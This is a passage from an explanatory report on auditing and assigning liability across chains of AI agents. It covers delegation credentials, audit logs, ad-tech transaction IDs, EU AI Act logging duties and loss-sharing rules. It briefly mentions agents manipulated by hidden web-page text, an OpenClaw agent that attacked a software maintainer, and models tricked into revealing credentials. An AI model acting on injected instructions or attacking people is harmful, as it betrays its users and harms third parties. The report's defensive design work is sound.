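The usual defence is to make a copied token useless. The token can expire within minutes, and the agent can be required to sign each request with a private key that never leaves its own system. Kasselman and colleagues add that the AI model inside an agent must never have access to the credentials, so that an attacker can't trick the model into revealing them. These measures work well against outsiders, but they don't stop an agent that has been manipulated by hidden text on a web page, because that agent signs its requests with its own genuine key. In that case, the limits in the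 grant determine how much damage the agent can do.

Those limits may be too loose to help. A busy manager could sign a grant to "buy whatever the factory needs", and the credential would prove that she had authorised almost any purchase. NIST's staff note that companies have struggled for decades to stop giving human employees overly broad access, and expect agents to make the problem worse. Newer extensions to OAuth let an agent ask for permission for one specific purchase instead of a whole category.

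Narrow grants mean more requests for approval, however, and people who get too many start clicking "allow" without reading. Attackers exploit this habit by sending a victim login prompts until the victim accepts one. South and colleagues suggest fixed rules for routine actions and human approval for unusual or sensitive ones. For instance, the pump company's agent might be allowed to reorder valves the company has bought before, and have to ask the manager only about new suppliers. This seems sensible, but someone still has to decide in advance what counts as unusual.

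### Anonymity and control of the registry

A system that links every agent to a named person would make it harder to act anonymously. Someone whose agent is comparing divorce lawyers or clinics may have good reasons to withhold their name. Designers can reduce what is disclosed by letting an agent prove one fact, such as that it has a valid grant, without revealing other details. Prasad and colleagues offer settings that show a recipient only part of the chain, or only the agent it is dealing with.

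Hiding a credential's contents doesn't hide that somebody checked it. Otsuka and colleagues warn that a record of when an agent sought verification, and from whom, could reveal in detail what its owner does. They found no existing system that offers both strong privacy and records useful for investigations. Complete anonymity also harms people, such as the software maintainer who could not find out who ran the OpenClaw agent that attacked him. As a compromise, an independent body could hold the owner's name and release it only under a court order, but people would have to trust that body.

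Control over the registry raises a similar problem. Whichever organisation decides which keys are genuine and which to revoke could shut out a competitor or charge for entry. Verifiable credentials, a format from the standards body W3C, reduce this power because any organisation can issue a credential and others can check it without a central provider. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that even decentralised systems need someone to maintain the lists of trusted issuers and revoked credentials.

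Large companies are helping to write the rules. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, set up a working group on agents in April 2026 and is developing payment specifications. The payment work draws on initial contributions from Google and Mastercard (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Both companies know a great deal about payments and have a commercial interest in how agents make them. It is probably safer for an industry body with many members to manage AP2 than for Google to manage it alone, but small firms and users may still have little say.

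Strict requirements could also exclude honest people who lack the resources to meet them, such as a hobbyist or small supplier with no staff to manage keys. If a service rejects every agent without approved credentials, Otsuka and colleagues expect some of those it rejects to move to channels that nobody monitors. They suggest demanding strong credentials only for high-risk actions. An unregistered agent could then still ask the valve supplier for a price, but it would need a signed grant before spending £9,200 on someone's behalf.

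## Recording what happened and letting auditors read it

A signed credential can prove that B had permission to buy certified valves. To find out that B then asked C for ordinary ones, the pump company needs a record of what B did. Engineers already know how to produce one, but getting another firm to hand it over is harder, as the advertising auditors found, and depends mostly on contracts and law.

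### What a record needs

Suppose an investigator has to reconstruct the valve order from files alone. B's firm handled 900 orders that day, so she needs an order number that every agent copied into its log. PwC's auditors had no such number for individual ad impressions.

The number shows which entries belong together but not their order. B may have sent the same request to three suppliers, and the firms' clocks may disagree by a few seconds, so each entry also has to record which entry led to it. These links form a tree. Besanson borrows this structure from the tools engineers use to follow one request through many computers, and uses it to guard against "attribution dilution" when tasks pass between agents.

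The investigator then needs both the instruction B received and the one it sent. Each looks normal by itself, since companies order certified and uncertified valves every day, so she can see the mistake only by comparing them. She also needs a record of B's actions and their results, including failed attempts.

All four firms have to use a common format, with the same currency, time zone and field names, or she will have to spend time converting the data, as PwC's data scientists did. They also have to protect the record from later changes and keep it until an investigator asks for it.

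B's record of the order might look like this.

| Field | B's entry |
|---|---|
| Order number | PV-2291 |
| This entry, and the one that led to it | B-07, from A-03 |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:02:14 UTC |
| Instruction received from A | Buy 400 certified pressure valves for at most £10,000 |
| Instruction sent to C | 400 pressure valves at the best price |
| Conditions | Quantity: passed on. Budget: withheld on purpose. Certification: blank |
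| Action | Accepted C's offer at £23 each and gave C the payment token |
| Result | C confirmed the order for £9,200 |
| Fingerprint of the previous entry in B's log | 9f3c 71ab |
| Signature | B's firm |
| Keep until | 14 September 2029 |

A real log would spread this over several timestamped entries and use a longer fingerprint. Ordinary software could still flag the blank beside "Certification" before C shipped anything.

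The record leaves out B's reasons. An AI agent's explanation of its own behaviour may help an engineer, but it is still a statement from the party under investigation. The messages are better evidence because C also has copies. If C signs a receipt containing a fingerprint of B's message, neither firm can later pass off a different version as the original.

### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the verdict an auditor has to reach and works out what evidence it requires. A verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and how far anyone can trust the record. The paper derives a condition from each part, and the valve order could fail any of these conditions.

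| Condition | The auditor's question | How B's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It has an entry for the message to C but not the text |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier attempt to buy certified valves |
| Policy checkability | Did the action break a rule? | It has no field for certification |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names C but not A or the pump company |
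| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Staff can edit it after a complaint |

The earlier attempt could change the verdict. If B first asked for certified valves, found none within the budget and tried again without the word "certified", it made a decision that somebody should have approved. If it asked only once, without the word, it probably made a mistake. Most logging tools represent retries and approvals poorly. If the log shows no approval, B may never have asked for one or may have failed to log the answer. Explicit markers for the start and end of each stage might show which happened, but Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

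The framework measures most conditions by both coverage and fidelity, since a log can include every event and still be useless. Suppose B took five actions that matter, and an auditor needs eight facts about each to reconstruct it. If the log has an entry for all five actions but only two of the eight facts in each, its coverage is 100%, which a supplier could truthfully advertise, but its fidelity is 25%.

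Evidence integrity has four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system only lets people add entries. At the third, each entry also contains a fingerprint of the one before, so changing one breaks every later link. At the highest, the firm also signs the entries, and outsiders can check them without relying on its systems. A signature does not prove that B's firm recorded the truth, or that nobody changed an old log before the firm signed it.

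### One missing field

The framework's main formal result concerns rules that software can check. Such a rule has three possible verdicts: complied, violated, or undecidable. Write F for the set of fields the rule requires. If some field in F is absent from every entry that could bear on the rule, then

verdict = undecidable

however many other events the log contains. Suppose the pump company requires a manager to approve any new supplier. If the log has no field for approvals, a million entries about prices and delivery times will not tell an auditor whether B obeyed the rule.

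Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and the proof takes a few lines because they define a decidable rule as one whose required fields are all present. Taken literally, this definition can also overstate the harm done by a missing field. Suppose a single rule requires certified valves and a price of at most £10,000. A log showing a payment of £12,000 proves a violation even if it has no field for certification. Splitting the rule in two avoids the problem, since an auditor can then decide the price rule and leave the certification rule open.

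Designers should write the rules before designing the log. The method suits rules about fields, such as a certificate number or an approval. It does not yet handle rules that require somebody to interpret text, such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer".

### Can ordinary systems keep such records?

The case for building these records rests on three separate tests, all using tools that Nian and colleagues helped develop. They have not yet fully audited one working system.

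The first test used an automated scanner to look for weaknesses in the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from an AI model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

These security findings do not measure how well anyone could audit the projects. Nian and colleagues reason that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible. But the 617 findings are warnings, and only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner reported 680 findings in OpenClaw, then classed 615 of them as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to trust its plug-ins. The two scans covered different software,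 so the share of false alarms among the 617 may differ.

The second test is more encouraging. Software called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, compares it with the operator's rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It then writes a signed log entry linked to the previous one. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by at most 23.1 milliseconds. An AI model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1% even to a fast response, and about a second in total over 100 calls.

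Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Each false alarm may need somebody's attention. For agent chains, the more important limitation is that Aegis records which agent made a call but not the full sequence of agents that led to it. It could keep an excellent record of B's purchase without showing that the request came from the pump company. Logging can be fast enough that speed is a poor excuse for skipping it, but fast logging within each firm does not link the firms' records.

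The third test measured what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Each agent's model had a slight statistical bias in its word choices, set by a secret key, and an auditor with the keys looked for the bias in the finished text. With four to six agents working together, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the word fragments to the right agent.

When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method's agent-level accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the alternatives. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result is weak unless the measure requires more than picking one agent. The method also works only if every firm adds the bias in advance and enough of the text survives. An invoice from D would contain none of B's words, and analyzing it could not reveal a condition that B had left out.

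### How gaps add up

Longer chains are harder to reconstruct, even when every firm keeps fairly good records. If each hop is recorded with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a chain of n hops is complete is pⁿ. A five-hop chain is complete 77% of the time when p is 0.95, and 59% of the time when p is 0.90.

| Chance that each hop is recorded | Three hops | Five hops | Ten hops |
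|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 59% | 35% |

Real failures are not independent. Firms may rent the same logging service, delete their logs on the same schedule or copy the same faulty software. If one shared service fails for 5% of orders, all five hops lose their records of the same orders, and 95% of chains remain complete. At the other extreme, each hop could lose records of a different 5% of orders, leaving only 75% of chains complete. The 77% calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the lowest possible share.

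But an average across all orders doesn't help much if the missing records are the ones people need. A firm has no reason to hide its record of an order that went well. Suppose each of five firms would produce its record for 95% of all orders but only 60% of disputed ones. If the firms decide separately, a complete record would be available for about 8% of disputes (0.6⁵).

If sender and receiver both log each message, a message is lost only when both logs are missing. When each log has a 95% chance of being available, this happens 0.25% of the time, and the chance of recovering all five messages rises from 77% to about 99%. When each log has a 90% chance, it rises from 59% to about 95%. In the valve order, an investigator without B's log could still see from A's log that "certified" went into B, and from C's log that it did not come out. She would not know what B did in between, and the method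 fails if two neighbouring firms both withhold their logs.

### Getting other firms to open their logs

The pump company may have a contract only with the firm that runs A. A right to audit A under that contract would not extend to B, C or D. To cover them, the contract has to require that A pass work only to agents whose operators accept the same audit terms, including the duty to impose those terms on the next operator.

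ISBA's taskforce wrote a standard permission letter for requesting access from advertising firms after the event, and firms can decline. Agents can choose one another in seconds, so operators have to give permission before the handover. A's software could check that B's operator has accepted the terms, much as it checks a credential, and choose another agent if not. The terms would also have to set a deadline for producing records and specify which fields to include. Otherwise, a firm could comply by sending monthly totals. How much a firm should pay for failing to produce the records is a question of liability.

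The pump company can usually enforce such clauses only in contracts it is party to, so if D's firm refuses, the company may have to rely on C's firm to insist. Large customers could demand these terms more easily than the researcher booking a hotel, as with the disclosure of commissions.

An independent custodian could make auditors less dependent on each firm later. The cheaper option is for B's firm to send only fingerprints of its entries as it makes them. The custodian learns no prices or names, and can later confirm that the log B's firm produces is the original. But the fingerprints are useless if the firm deletes the log. Depositing encrypted copies of the full entries would solve that problem, but somebody would have to decide when to open them, and thieves would have one place to attack. The custodian should earn nothing from the transactions whose records it stores.

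Trade secrets are a good reason to limit who reads the record, but not to go without one. An auditor could see B's whole log, including the secret budget, and report only that B received the certification condition and did not pass it on. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, access controls and cryptographic methods that reveal one part of a record while proving that the rest is unchanged. They leave open which of these would preserve enough detail for an audit, and how several firms could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the complete record.

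Personal data is harder to handle because deleting the log may be the safest way to protect it. If the researcher's agent booked her flight around a hospital appointment, the reason could stay in its log for months. The hotel group never needs that detail, so her agent should leave it out of the request. She could keep a copy of the full exchange, while the companies keep shorter records and fingerprints that would confirm her copy in a dispute. This protects her privacy better, but it requires her to keep evidence that most people would delete.

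### The fight over a shared identifier

The simplest item in B's record is a number shared by everyone in the chain, and it caused one of the most bitter technical disputes in advertising. OpenRTB, the standard for bid requests, has included this number, called a transaction ID, since 2013. Prebid, the auction software publishers use, began supporting it in June 2023. McGrath (2025) reports in *Prebid.org Clarifies Transaction ID Updates in Prebid.js* that publishers had to switch it on themselves, a policy based on legal guidance and publishers' concerns about sharing data.

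Suppose the newspaper offers the space beside its marathon article through four SSPs. The shoe company's DSP receives four invitations and uses their shared transaction ID to recognize that they concern the same impression. In August 2025 a committee of publishers at Prebid voted to give each SSP a different ID, so in the new version of the software the four invitations no longer shared one.

Buyers objected that they had lost their means of spotting duplicates. Digiday's *Ad tech briefing one last row before back to school* describes the ID as a way for DSPs to cut through excessive duplication and send more money to good publishers. A DSP that cannot recognise duplicates may bid more than once for the same space and pay more. The Trade Desk also argued that the IDs helped the market as a whole, beyond individual advertisers, according to PPC Land's *Prebid clarifies transaction ID policy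 after industry confusion*. IAB Tech Lab took the buyers' side on the change. Katsur, its chief executive, warned that it "risks undermining the integrity and consistency of open technical standards", as quoted in The Current's *‘Creating more complexity’* (2025). (The Trade Desk owns The Current.)

Publishers feared that buyers would use the ID to pay them less. The newspaper might set a minimum price of £8 per thousand impressions at one SSP and £6 at another, perhaps because the second reaches different advertisers. A DSP that knows both invitations concern the same reader can ignore the first and buy at £6. AdExchanger's *Can Publishers Trust The Trade Desk's New Wrapper?* attributes the change to this kind of concern, because buyers who could link requests might bypass publishers' controls, including those on price. PPC Land's *Publishers drive Prebid transaction ID changes amid yield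 protection concerns* reports the related worry that buyers would lower their bids.

Both sides had a good case, because the ID exposes wasteful duplication but also gives buyers information they can use in bargaining. Some buyers had already made it a condition of spending, so publishers had less choice than the software's settings appeared to give them.

Despite the controversy, only about 1% of Prebid traffic used the new method by October 2025, because publishers are slow to install new versions. McGrath announced an update that would let publishers choose between a common ID and separate ones. He also denied that a small group of resellers had driven the change, and attributed it to a broad consensus. But Digiday's *The great TID controversy takes another turn* reports that Prebid had introduced the change with little public notice, which gave critics reason to worry about who controls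 a shared standard.

The Trade Desk built its own version of the auction software. Publishers that use it have to share a common ID, according to AdExchanger's *The Trade Desk’s Auction Evolutions Bring High Drama To The Prebid Summit*. A large buyer can thus use commercial pressure to make publishers share an ID that a standards committee has made optional.

Much of the conflict came from using the same ID for buyers and auditors. Buyers want to recognise duplicates during the auction, in a fraction of a second, while auditors can wait for months. The newspaper could give each SSP a different ID and keep a private table linking the IDs, which an auditor could read later. This would answer the publishers' objection and keep the sale traceable, but it would not satisfy buyers, who want to avoid duplicates before paying for them.

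The same difficulty would arise with valves. Suppose A asks two sourcing agents for quotations and both approach C. If both requests carry the number PV-2291, C knows that there is only one order and that it may win the sale through either agent, so it has less reason to lower its price. Each agent could instead issue a new number when it passes the request on, and privately record which number it replaced. C would learn less, and an auditor could still follow the links. But if one firm's record were missing, the auditor could not connect the steps before and after it, as a common number would allow. For sensitive purchases, it may be worth leaving a copy of each link with the independent custodian.

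### What the EU AI Act requires

A law can compel firms to keep logs. The AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk, but these duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

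Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains the duties themselves.

| Who | Duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name | Make the system able to log events automatically, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and give authorities access on a reasoned request |
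| Deployer, which uses it | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Supplier of a model, tool or service used in it | Agree in writing with the provider on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply |

Other laws, particularly on personal data, can change the six-month minimum. An auditor who needed nine months to collect the records, as PwC did, could find that firms had lawfully deleted them.

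These rules probably would not cover either of the purchases used as examples here. Buying valves or booking a hotel is not normally one of the listed uses, so the pump company and the researcher would gain nothing from the rules. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered.

Suppose an employer's screening agent sends applications to a second firm's agent, which asks a third firm's agent to check qualifications. The Act requires logs that make "the functioning of a high-risk AI system" traceable, which means one system at a time. Each provider or deployer of a high-risk system keeps the logs it controls. The logging articles do not require the firms to use a common identifier or record which agent sent each request, and they do not give a rejected applicant the right to read the logs.

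The written agreement with suppliers comes closest to a rule that reaches across companies. It could require the second firm to supply logs if the employer's provider needs them to comply, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaching the duty. It is unclear how far this duty applies when an agent finds another agent during a task, because the firms may not have negotiated an agreement beforehand. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are mostly exempt. The EU's AI Office may publish model terms for these agreements, which could include a shared identifier and an audit clause for every hop, but firms would not have to use them.

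Regulators have stronger powers than PwC had. An authority can ask each provider for its logs and assemble the chain itself. For the systems it supervises directly, the AI Office can enter a firm's premises, copy its records and order it to preserve data. With these powers, regulators could get records that a firm refuses to share, but not data that nobody recorded.

The details of what to record remain unsettled. Systems that follow the EU's official technical standards will be presumed to comply with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The remaining standards could still include an identifier that works across companies, and firms building their logs now could add one cheaply without waiting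 for the standards.

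## Who should bear the loss

Suppose the pump company now wants its £9,200 back, and the 400 uncertified valves have no resale value. B's firm is insolvent, and its liquidator expects to pay creditors 10p in the pound. B's log shows that it sent C a message but doesn't include the text, and C's firm cannot find its records. B did in fact leave out the certification condition, but a court could not tell from this evidence whether B left it out or C ignored it.

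### Five rules for the same order

The table assumes that the other three firms are solvent and that firms sharing a loss share it equally.

| Rule | Who ends up paying the £9,200 | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The first deployer pays and claims back | A's firm £8,280, B's liquidator £920 | Choosing careful, solvent partners |
| All four firms are jointly liable | A's, C's and D's firms £2,990 each, B's liquidator £230 | Watching the whole chain, or staying out of it |
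| Each firm pays according to its fault | The pump company £9,200, because it can't prove whose fault it was | Taking care, but also leaving no evidence |
| The party best placed to prevent the harm pays | A's firm £9,200, if the court thinks A should have checked the quotation | Cheap safeguards |
| The court presumes fault in any firm without records | C's firm £8,740, B's liquidator £460 | Keeping records |

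A's firm is the first deployer because it put A to work for the pump company. Under the first rule, it pays for the loss without anyone investigating B or C, then claims against B's firm under their contract. A asked for certified valves and got uncertified ones, so B's firm broke the contract whichever agent caused the mistake. A's log is enough to prove the breach, so the missing records matter least under this rule.

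But A did nothing wrong, and Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) object in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that putting the full burden on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They are writing about regulation, where responsibility implies blame. Their objection is weaker if the payment is just a cost of selling the service, because A chose B and A's firm can raise its prices to cover such losses.

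Joint liability protects the pump company best, because the company can collect the whole sum from any one solvent firm. It would probably choose D's firm, since payment firms tend to have money. The four firms would then owe £2,300 each, and the three solvent ones would split the £2,070 that B's liquidator can't pay. D's firm would lose £2,990 in total, though it saw only the order's invoice. It might then refuse to work with small or unfamiliar suppliers.

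Making firms pay according to fault seems the fairest rule, but it's the one under which the pump company recovers the least. Even with perfect evidence that B was entirely to blame, the company would recover only £920. Without that evidence it would recover nothing, so a firm that keeps poor logs does better than one whose logs show its mistake.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In advertising, the ad networks, which could withdraw shared seller IDs, also responded best to notices about them. It is harder to say who could most cheaply have prevented the valve mistake. B could have copied one more word, A could have checked the quotation, and C could have stated in its offer that the valves were uncertified. The party best placed to prevent a loss may also be unable to pay for it. If the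 court chose B, for example, the pump company would again get £920. Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while leaving most of it with the firm that uses the AI. That may suit a regulator, but weighing four factors for each of several firms could easily cost more than £9,200.

The presumption about records produces the least fair result here, because C's firm pays for B's mistake. But it is easy to apply, and it would have given C's firm a strong reason to keep its log. It would also give a firm that has lost its log a reason to invent one, so it works best when the other side has signed a receipt for each message. C's firm should be free to rebut the presumption, for instance if the liquidator finds the text of B's message.

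Two of these rules work better together. A's firm could pay the pump company at once, and the presumption about records could then determine how the firms share the loss. The company would not have to wait for an investigation, and A's firm would benefit from having kept its log. But this depends on A's firm being solvent.

### Owing only what one has been paid

Advertising firms instead chose sequential liability clauses, under which an intermediary owes the next firm only what it has received. According to Digiday, agencies introduced these clauses to protect themselves against clients that did not pay. SSPs now put them in almost all their contracts with publishers.

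Suppose the shoe company pays £10,000 to its agency, the agency pays the DSP, and the DSP goes bankrupt before paying the SSP. The SSP then owes the newspaper nothing, and if it has already paid the newspaper, it can demand the money back, which is known in the trade as a clawback. The newspaper loses the money even though it ran the advertisements and the shoe company paid for them.

Payment schedules in online advertising make such losses likely. AdExchanger's *Sizmek's Bankruptcy Is Changing How The Supply Side Manages DSP Debts* explains that advertisers and agencies often pay DSPs after 90 or 120 days, while DSPs pay SSPs after 30 to 60. DSPs therefore have to borrow or raise money to cover the gap. Two of them failed, Sizmek in 2019 and MediaMath in 2023.

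| Failed DSP | Creditor | Sum owed | How the creditor treated publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizmek | SpotX | Almost $400,000 | Asked for money back, so most of the loss fell on them |
| Sizmek | PulsePoint | $295,000 | Absorbed most of the loss itself |
| Sizmek | Smart | About $250,000 | Had no significant payments to reclaim |
| MediaMath | Magnite | $12.6 million | Withheld or reduced payments |
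| MediaMath | PubMatic | $10.5 million | Reclaimed money, according to publishers |

AdExchanger's *Publishers Cry Foul As SSPs Claw Back Revenue Lost To MediaMath's Bankruptcy* reports that Google, Index Exchange, GumGum and Colossus promised not to use their right to reclaim MediaMath's unpaid bills from publishers. Other firms may have had no choice but to reclaim the money. Digiday points out that some had already paid publishers, expecting MediaMath to pay them, and could not afford to cover the gap.

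PubMatic seems to have absorbed part of what MediaMath owed it. PubMatic (2023), a quarterly report to investors, includes a $5.7 million charge for bad debt from a bankrupt DSP, and MediaPost's *PubMatic reports flat income, narrows loss* (2023) connects the debt to MediaMath. The charge is a little over half of the amount owed, and publishers may have borne much of the rest.

AdExchanger's *MediaMath owes more than 100 million to at least 200 companies* explains that Goldman Sachs's loan to MediaMath was secured and would be repaid first, while the SSPs might get a small fraction of what they were owed. MediaMath's assets sold for $22 million. Law360 reports that a French advertising firm also agreed to pay over $14 million, about 82% of its outstanding bill. That money went to MediaMath's bankruptcy estate, not directly to the SSPs and publishers that had supplied advertising space.

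The main argument against sequential liability is that it moves the loss away from the firms best able to prevent it. An SSP decides which DSPs may buy on credit and can see which ones are paying late, which a publisher usually can't see. Smart lost little because it never gave a DSP more than 30 days' credit and refused to let any buyer's debt reach a million dollars. After the Sizmek failure, PubMatic's chief executive talked of making DSPs prepay above a certain limit. Four years later, MediaMath owed PubMatic nearly twice the $5.9 million that Sizmek had owed, though PubMatic's business may have grown in that time.

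SSPs were still somewhat cautious despite the clause. Before the bankruptcy, SpotX had cut Sizmek's spending to its lowest level in more than a year, even though publishers would bear most of any loss. SpotX had lost money when another DSP failed the year before, and clawbacks annoy clients.

SSPs can also argue that their fees are too small for the risk. An SSP that takes 10% of a £10,000 campaign earns £1,000 but risks £9,000 if it pays the newspaper in advance. One default cancels the fees from nine other campaigns. Publishers want SSPs to accept the risk anyway. Collins's *Payment Liability* describes a similar deadlock in the wider media business, where media companies expect joint liability and agencies insist on sequential liability.

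If the firms in the valve order used such clauses, each would owe compensation only after the next firm had paid it. A's firm would collect £920 from B's liquidator and pass it on, and the pump company would bear the other £8,280. Like the newspaper, the company would lose money through the failure of a firm it had no part in choosing.

### When the author of a standard is responsible

An organisation can shape a chain without handling any of its transactions. IAB Europe, a trade body, wrote the rules behind many of the consent banners on European websites. When a visitor answers one, software turns the choices into a short code, the TC String, and passes it to advertising firms. In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000, and IAB Europe replied that it had only written a standard.

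In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held in *IAB Europe* (case C-604/22) that the TC String is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an internet address. It also held that a standard-setter can be a "joint controller", one of the parties legally responsible for processing data, if it influences the processing for its own purposes and helps decide why and how it happens. A standard-setter can be a joint controller even if it can't see the data, but it is not automatically responsible for what others do with the data afterwards.

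The Market Court in Brussels applied this ruling in May 2025. It annulled the authority's decision on procedural grounds, but agreed that IAB Europe was a joint controller for the creation and use of the TC String and upheld the fine. It did not accept that IAB Europe was a joint controller for the auctions run under the OpenRTB standard.

The distinction suggests that an organisation that only publishes a message format for agents is less exposed to liability than one that also decides which data agents must share, admits members and disciplines them. If the second organisation's rules made the researcher's agent reveal her hospital appointment to every hotel, it might be held responsible for the disclosure. The ruling would not make it pay for the valves, because the certification condition was not personal data and the case concerned only data protection law.

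### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues base their proposal for delegation between agents on contracts. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C fails, A holds B liable and B claims from C. They worry that responsibility may still disappear in a long chain, since no user can be expected to audit agents several steps away. They therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the user for fresh authority.

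With a firebreak at A, A's firm would pay the pump company £9,200, as under the first-deployer rule, but A could refuse the risk before handing over the order. Whether A's firm would accept depends on the price. Suppose it charges £50 per order and one order in 100 causes a loss of this size. The expected loss is £92 per order, so the fee would have to rise to £142 to cover it. If only one order in 1,000 fails, the expected loss is £9.20. The scheme is affordable if failures are rare, but nobody yet has good figures for how often such chains fail.

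If A's firm finds the risk too expensive, A will stop and ask the manager to approve B, a company she may never have heard of. If she agrees, she may bear the loss because she authorised the handover. An operator could turn these requests into routine waivers, and Tomašev and colleagues warn against placing people in a chain merely to absorb liability.

A better-placed firebreak would avoid some of this. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks before irreversible steps, such as the payment here. If the system had stopped just before D collected the money and shown the manager an offer for 400 valves with no certificate, she would have had a real decision to make. But D would need some way to reach her, and in the original order it did not even have her company's name.

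Insolvency is a greater problem for the scheme. Suppose the only firebreak had been at B. B's firm would have accepted all liability and then gone bankrupt, leaving the pump company with £920. If accepting liability also released the firms behind C and D, which is one possible reading of "non-transitive" liability, the pump company would be worse off than under joint liability. A firm that expects to fail can freely promise to accept liability, since it will not have to keep the promise.

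Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit money before starting a task and forfeit it if the work is bad. If a separate custodian held a £9,200 deposit from B's firm, it would cover the pump company's loss despite the bankruptcy. But if B's firm handled 900 such orders a day and each deposit stayed locked for 30 days, the firm would have about £248 million tied up. A 5% deposit would reduce this to £12.4 million but cover only £460 of the loss. The pump company would also have to post a matching deposit to dispute the work, and might not find the fault until after the deadline. The agent's reputation score would then fall, but this would have little effect on a bankrupt firm.

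These protections cost money, and Tomašev and colleagues fear that safety could become a luxury, leaving poorer users to rely on unverified agents. They call for a minimum level of reliability for everyone. The researcher booking a hotel would benefit more from that minimum than from a sophisticated scheme for deposits.

### Dividing responsibility by formula

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes a formula that gives each agent in a chain an "accountability weight". The formula starts from the delegation degree, α, which is the fraction of decision authority that one agent transfers to the next. At α = 0 the next agent only makes recommendations, and at α = 1 it acts without review.

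An agent's weight is the share of authority that reaches it, multiplied by the fraction it keeps. For a chain with k sub-agents,

weight of sub-agent j = α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁)

and the last sub-agent keeps everything that reaches it, α₁ × α₂ × … × αₖ. Suppose an originator transfers authority to a first sub-agent with degree 0.8, which transfers authority to a second with degree 0.5. The first has a weight of 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the second has 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

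Sun's paper states that the weights always sum to one, but these sum to 0.8. The proof contains an error. Each weight except the last is the authority that reaches an agent minus the authority that reaches the next one, so when the weights are added, everything cancels except α₁, the authority that reached the first sub-agent. The sum is one only if the originator transfers all its authority.

The missing 0.2 most naturally belongs to the originator, because the paper defines α as the fraction transferred, which leaves the originator with 1 − α₁. But the paper defines accountability weights only for the sub-agents and never assigns the remainder to anyone. Adding a weight of 1 − α₁ for the originator would repair the result. On a £9,200 loss, the originator would then bear £1,840 and each sub-agent £3,680. Scaling up the two existing weights until they sum to one would also repair it, but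 each sub-agent would then bear £4,600 and the originator nothing.

The paper's proof of its ceiling on any one agent's weight is also faulty, though the result is correct. The ceiling is 1 − (1 − ᾱ)ᵏ, where ᾱ is the largest degree in the chain. One step of the proof implies that the first sub-agent's weight can't exceed 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in this example, but the weight is actually 0.4. No weight can exceed α₁, because no sub-agent can keep more authority than the first one received. This limit is simpler than the paper's ceiling and at least as strict. In this example it is 0.8, while the paper's ceiling is 0.96. The paper has no experiments yet. Its planned tests would check the ceiling on 10,000 random chains, but not whether the weights sum to one.

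Even with the arithmetic corrected, the weights measure authority rather than cause. They depend on the degrees set when each agent delegated, so they are the same whether B drops the condition or C ignores it. The agents in the valve order acted without review, so every degree was 1. The formula then assigns all the accountability to D, which only collected the money, and none to B.

Causes also don't divide into shares that add up to 100%. The order would have succeeded if B had copied the condition or if A had checked the quotation. Each failure was necessary for the loss, so neither is "half" of the cause. A court can still split the loss equally, but it would be deciding what is fair, not measuring how much each failure contributed.

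The weights could also encourage firms to supervise less, because an originator reduces its own share of the loss by transferring more authority. They may work best as shares that firms agree on in advance for cases in which nobody can establish the cause. Even then, the firms would probably want to adjust the shares for each firm's ability to pay.

### What current law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is the most important new law on AI agents and physical harm. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and the previous rules still apply to earlier products.

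Suppose the pump company's staff overlook the missing certificates and fit one of the valves to a household pump. The valve bursts and floods a home. The homeowner can claim from the pump company, which made the defective pump, without knowing that an AI agent was involved. The valve's manufacturer may be jointly liable, and whichever firm pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. Neither firm can use a contract term to avoid liability to the homeowner.

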